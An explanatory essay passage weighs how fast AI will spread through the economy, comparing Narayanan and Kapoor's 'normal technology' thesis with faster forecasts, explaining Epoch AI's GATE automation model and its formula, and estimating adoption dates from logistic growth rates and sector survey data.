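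People who expect fast diffusion often point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual chart compares it with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with services that began by invitation or subscription. They add that a year later ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI estimated in a 2025 study that around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Consumer uptake has been fast, but trying a free chatbot requires none of the reorganization that delayed the adoption of electricity.

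The more important argument, as Sarma and colleagues summarize it, is that AI much better than today's could learn on the job, adapt to each organization and solve its own deployment problems. A motor couldn't redesign the factory, but an AI might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator. This would shorten delays caused by reliability problems, integration and training, but it would do much less about a two-year clinical trial or a law that requires a human signature.

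AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become so capable that present estimates of its limits will be irrelevant. It also disputes the claim that people are slow to adopt unreliable AI when the stakes are high. When the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025, its owners briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is good evidence of how consumers behave, but weaker evidence of how hospitals would, because hospitals can lose their licenses.

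Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI, although they concede that it would make them more likely to be wrong. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near achieving it. That view is harder to defend after METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, but the finding doesn't affect their claim about hospitals and courts.

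They also hold that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, so it can be tested with adoption data but not with capability data. If AI that does whole jobs spread through regulated industries with a k above 1, that would be strong evidence against the thesis. A k of 0.15 even in software companies would seriously weaken the case for fast diffusion. Present evidence suggests that easily checked desk work is likely to change much faster than factories did, while work that depends on licenses, buildings or patients may not.

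### GATE, a model of automation and growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a forecast of compute to a forecast of the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute and so let AI do a larger share of labor tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research, so the process can accelerate.

The link between compute and work is a simple formula:

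share of tasks automated = f + (1 − f) × (G + log10 C − log10 T) ÷ G

C is the effective compute behind the best AI, including extra computation during use, and T is the amount needed to automate everything. f is the share already automated. G is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. The share stays at f below that range and at 100 percent above it.

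For example, if f is 5 percent, T is 10^34 FLOP and the gap G is 6, automation starts to rise at 10^28 FLOP and reaches 52.5 percent at 10^31. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the transition takes about five years. With a gap of 3, the transition starts later and takes about two and a half years. Nobody has measured the gap, so users of the model choose it from a wide range.

*GATE* also calculates how many "digital workers" the available chips can supply for each task. It divides the compute assigned to the task by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. Tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the value of the ones it can.

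The paper's results are scenarios that depend on these choices, not a forecast of a single growth rate. A smaller gap makes automation more abrupt. Stronger complementarity keeps growth low until most tasks are automated. Investors who are unsure that full automation is possible invest less and later, which delays it. In models built this way, growth also often levels off after full automation.

*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on science and technology outside AI itself, which could make its growth figures too low. But it also leaves out shortages of training data, laws that reserve work for people, and the difference between mental and physical tasks, all of which could make its automation dates too early. The model uses a fixed set of tasks, so people never find new kinds of work. Those who lose a task either move to another without friction or leave work for good. An imaginary planner makes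 every investment for the benefit of all consumers, and the model has no competing companies and no wages or interest rates to check against real ones.

*GATE* has no adoption curve, which is its most serious gap for dating common use. The model includes adjustment costs for building chips and other capital quickly, but once AI can do a task profitably in the model, it can be adopted without years of persuasion, retraining or legal reform. The model's automation dates are therefore closer to the earliest possible dates than to likely ones.

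### From a capability date to a date of use

A capability forecast gives the earliest date for competent use, though people sometimes deploy AI before it can do the job properly. Under stated conditions, the forecast can also give a range of later dates for widespread use. Suppose AI can first do some job in 2028, and a year later a product has 1 percent of its eventual users. If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate k per year, the product will reach half of them after another ln 99 ÷ k years, or about 4.6/k.

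| Speed of adoption | Half of eventual users |
|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | Early 2032 |
| k = 0.5 | Early 2038 |
| k = 0.15 (factory electrification) | About 2060 |

Moving the capability date by two years moves every row by two years, while the choice of k moves the result by decades. For someone planning for unemployment, adoption speed is therefore worth at least as much effort to estimate as the arrival of AGI. The survey date of 2116 for full automation of labor doesn't resolve how fast adoption will be, since respondents were asked to ignore adoption when answering that question.

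Capability and cost also suggest that AI should spread first in sectors where the work is digital, mistakes do little harm and someone can quickly check the result. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of US firms in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, against about 14 percent in retail. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture, transportation and construction among the slower adopters nationally. Regulation does not delay every use of AI. By early October, 27.6 percent of health care businesses used it, more than the national average, though much of that may be low-risk work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that surveys of doctors count transcribing dictated notes as AI use, and that only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024.

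AI companies and criminals can skip most of the delays. AI companies use their own models before anyone else can buy them, on work that needs no license, so AI can speed up AI research long before it changes the economy. Criminals don't wait for approval either, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption.

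A capability model can't predict what share of a profession will keep its jobs, whether wages will rise, or which tasks legislators will reserve for people, because those outcomes depend on demand, bargaining and politics. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's adoption figures can settle even how fast AI is spreading overall, because fast uptake and weak economic effects are consistent with both sides' accounts. More detailed surveys would help. Since November 2025, a supplement to the Census survey has included questions about AI use in 15 business functions, retraining, changes to workflows, and why some firms don't use AI. Repeating those questions every year would show whether the delays are shrinking as AI improves, which the two sides dispute.
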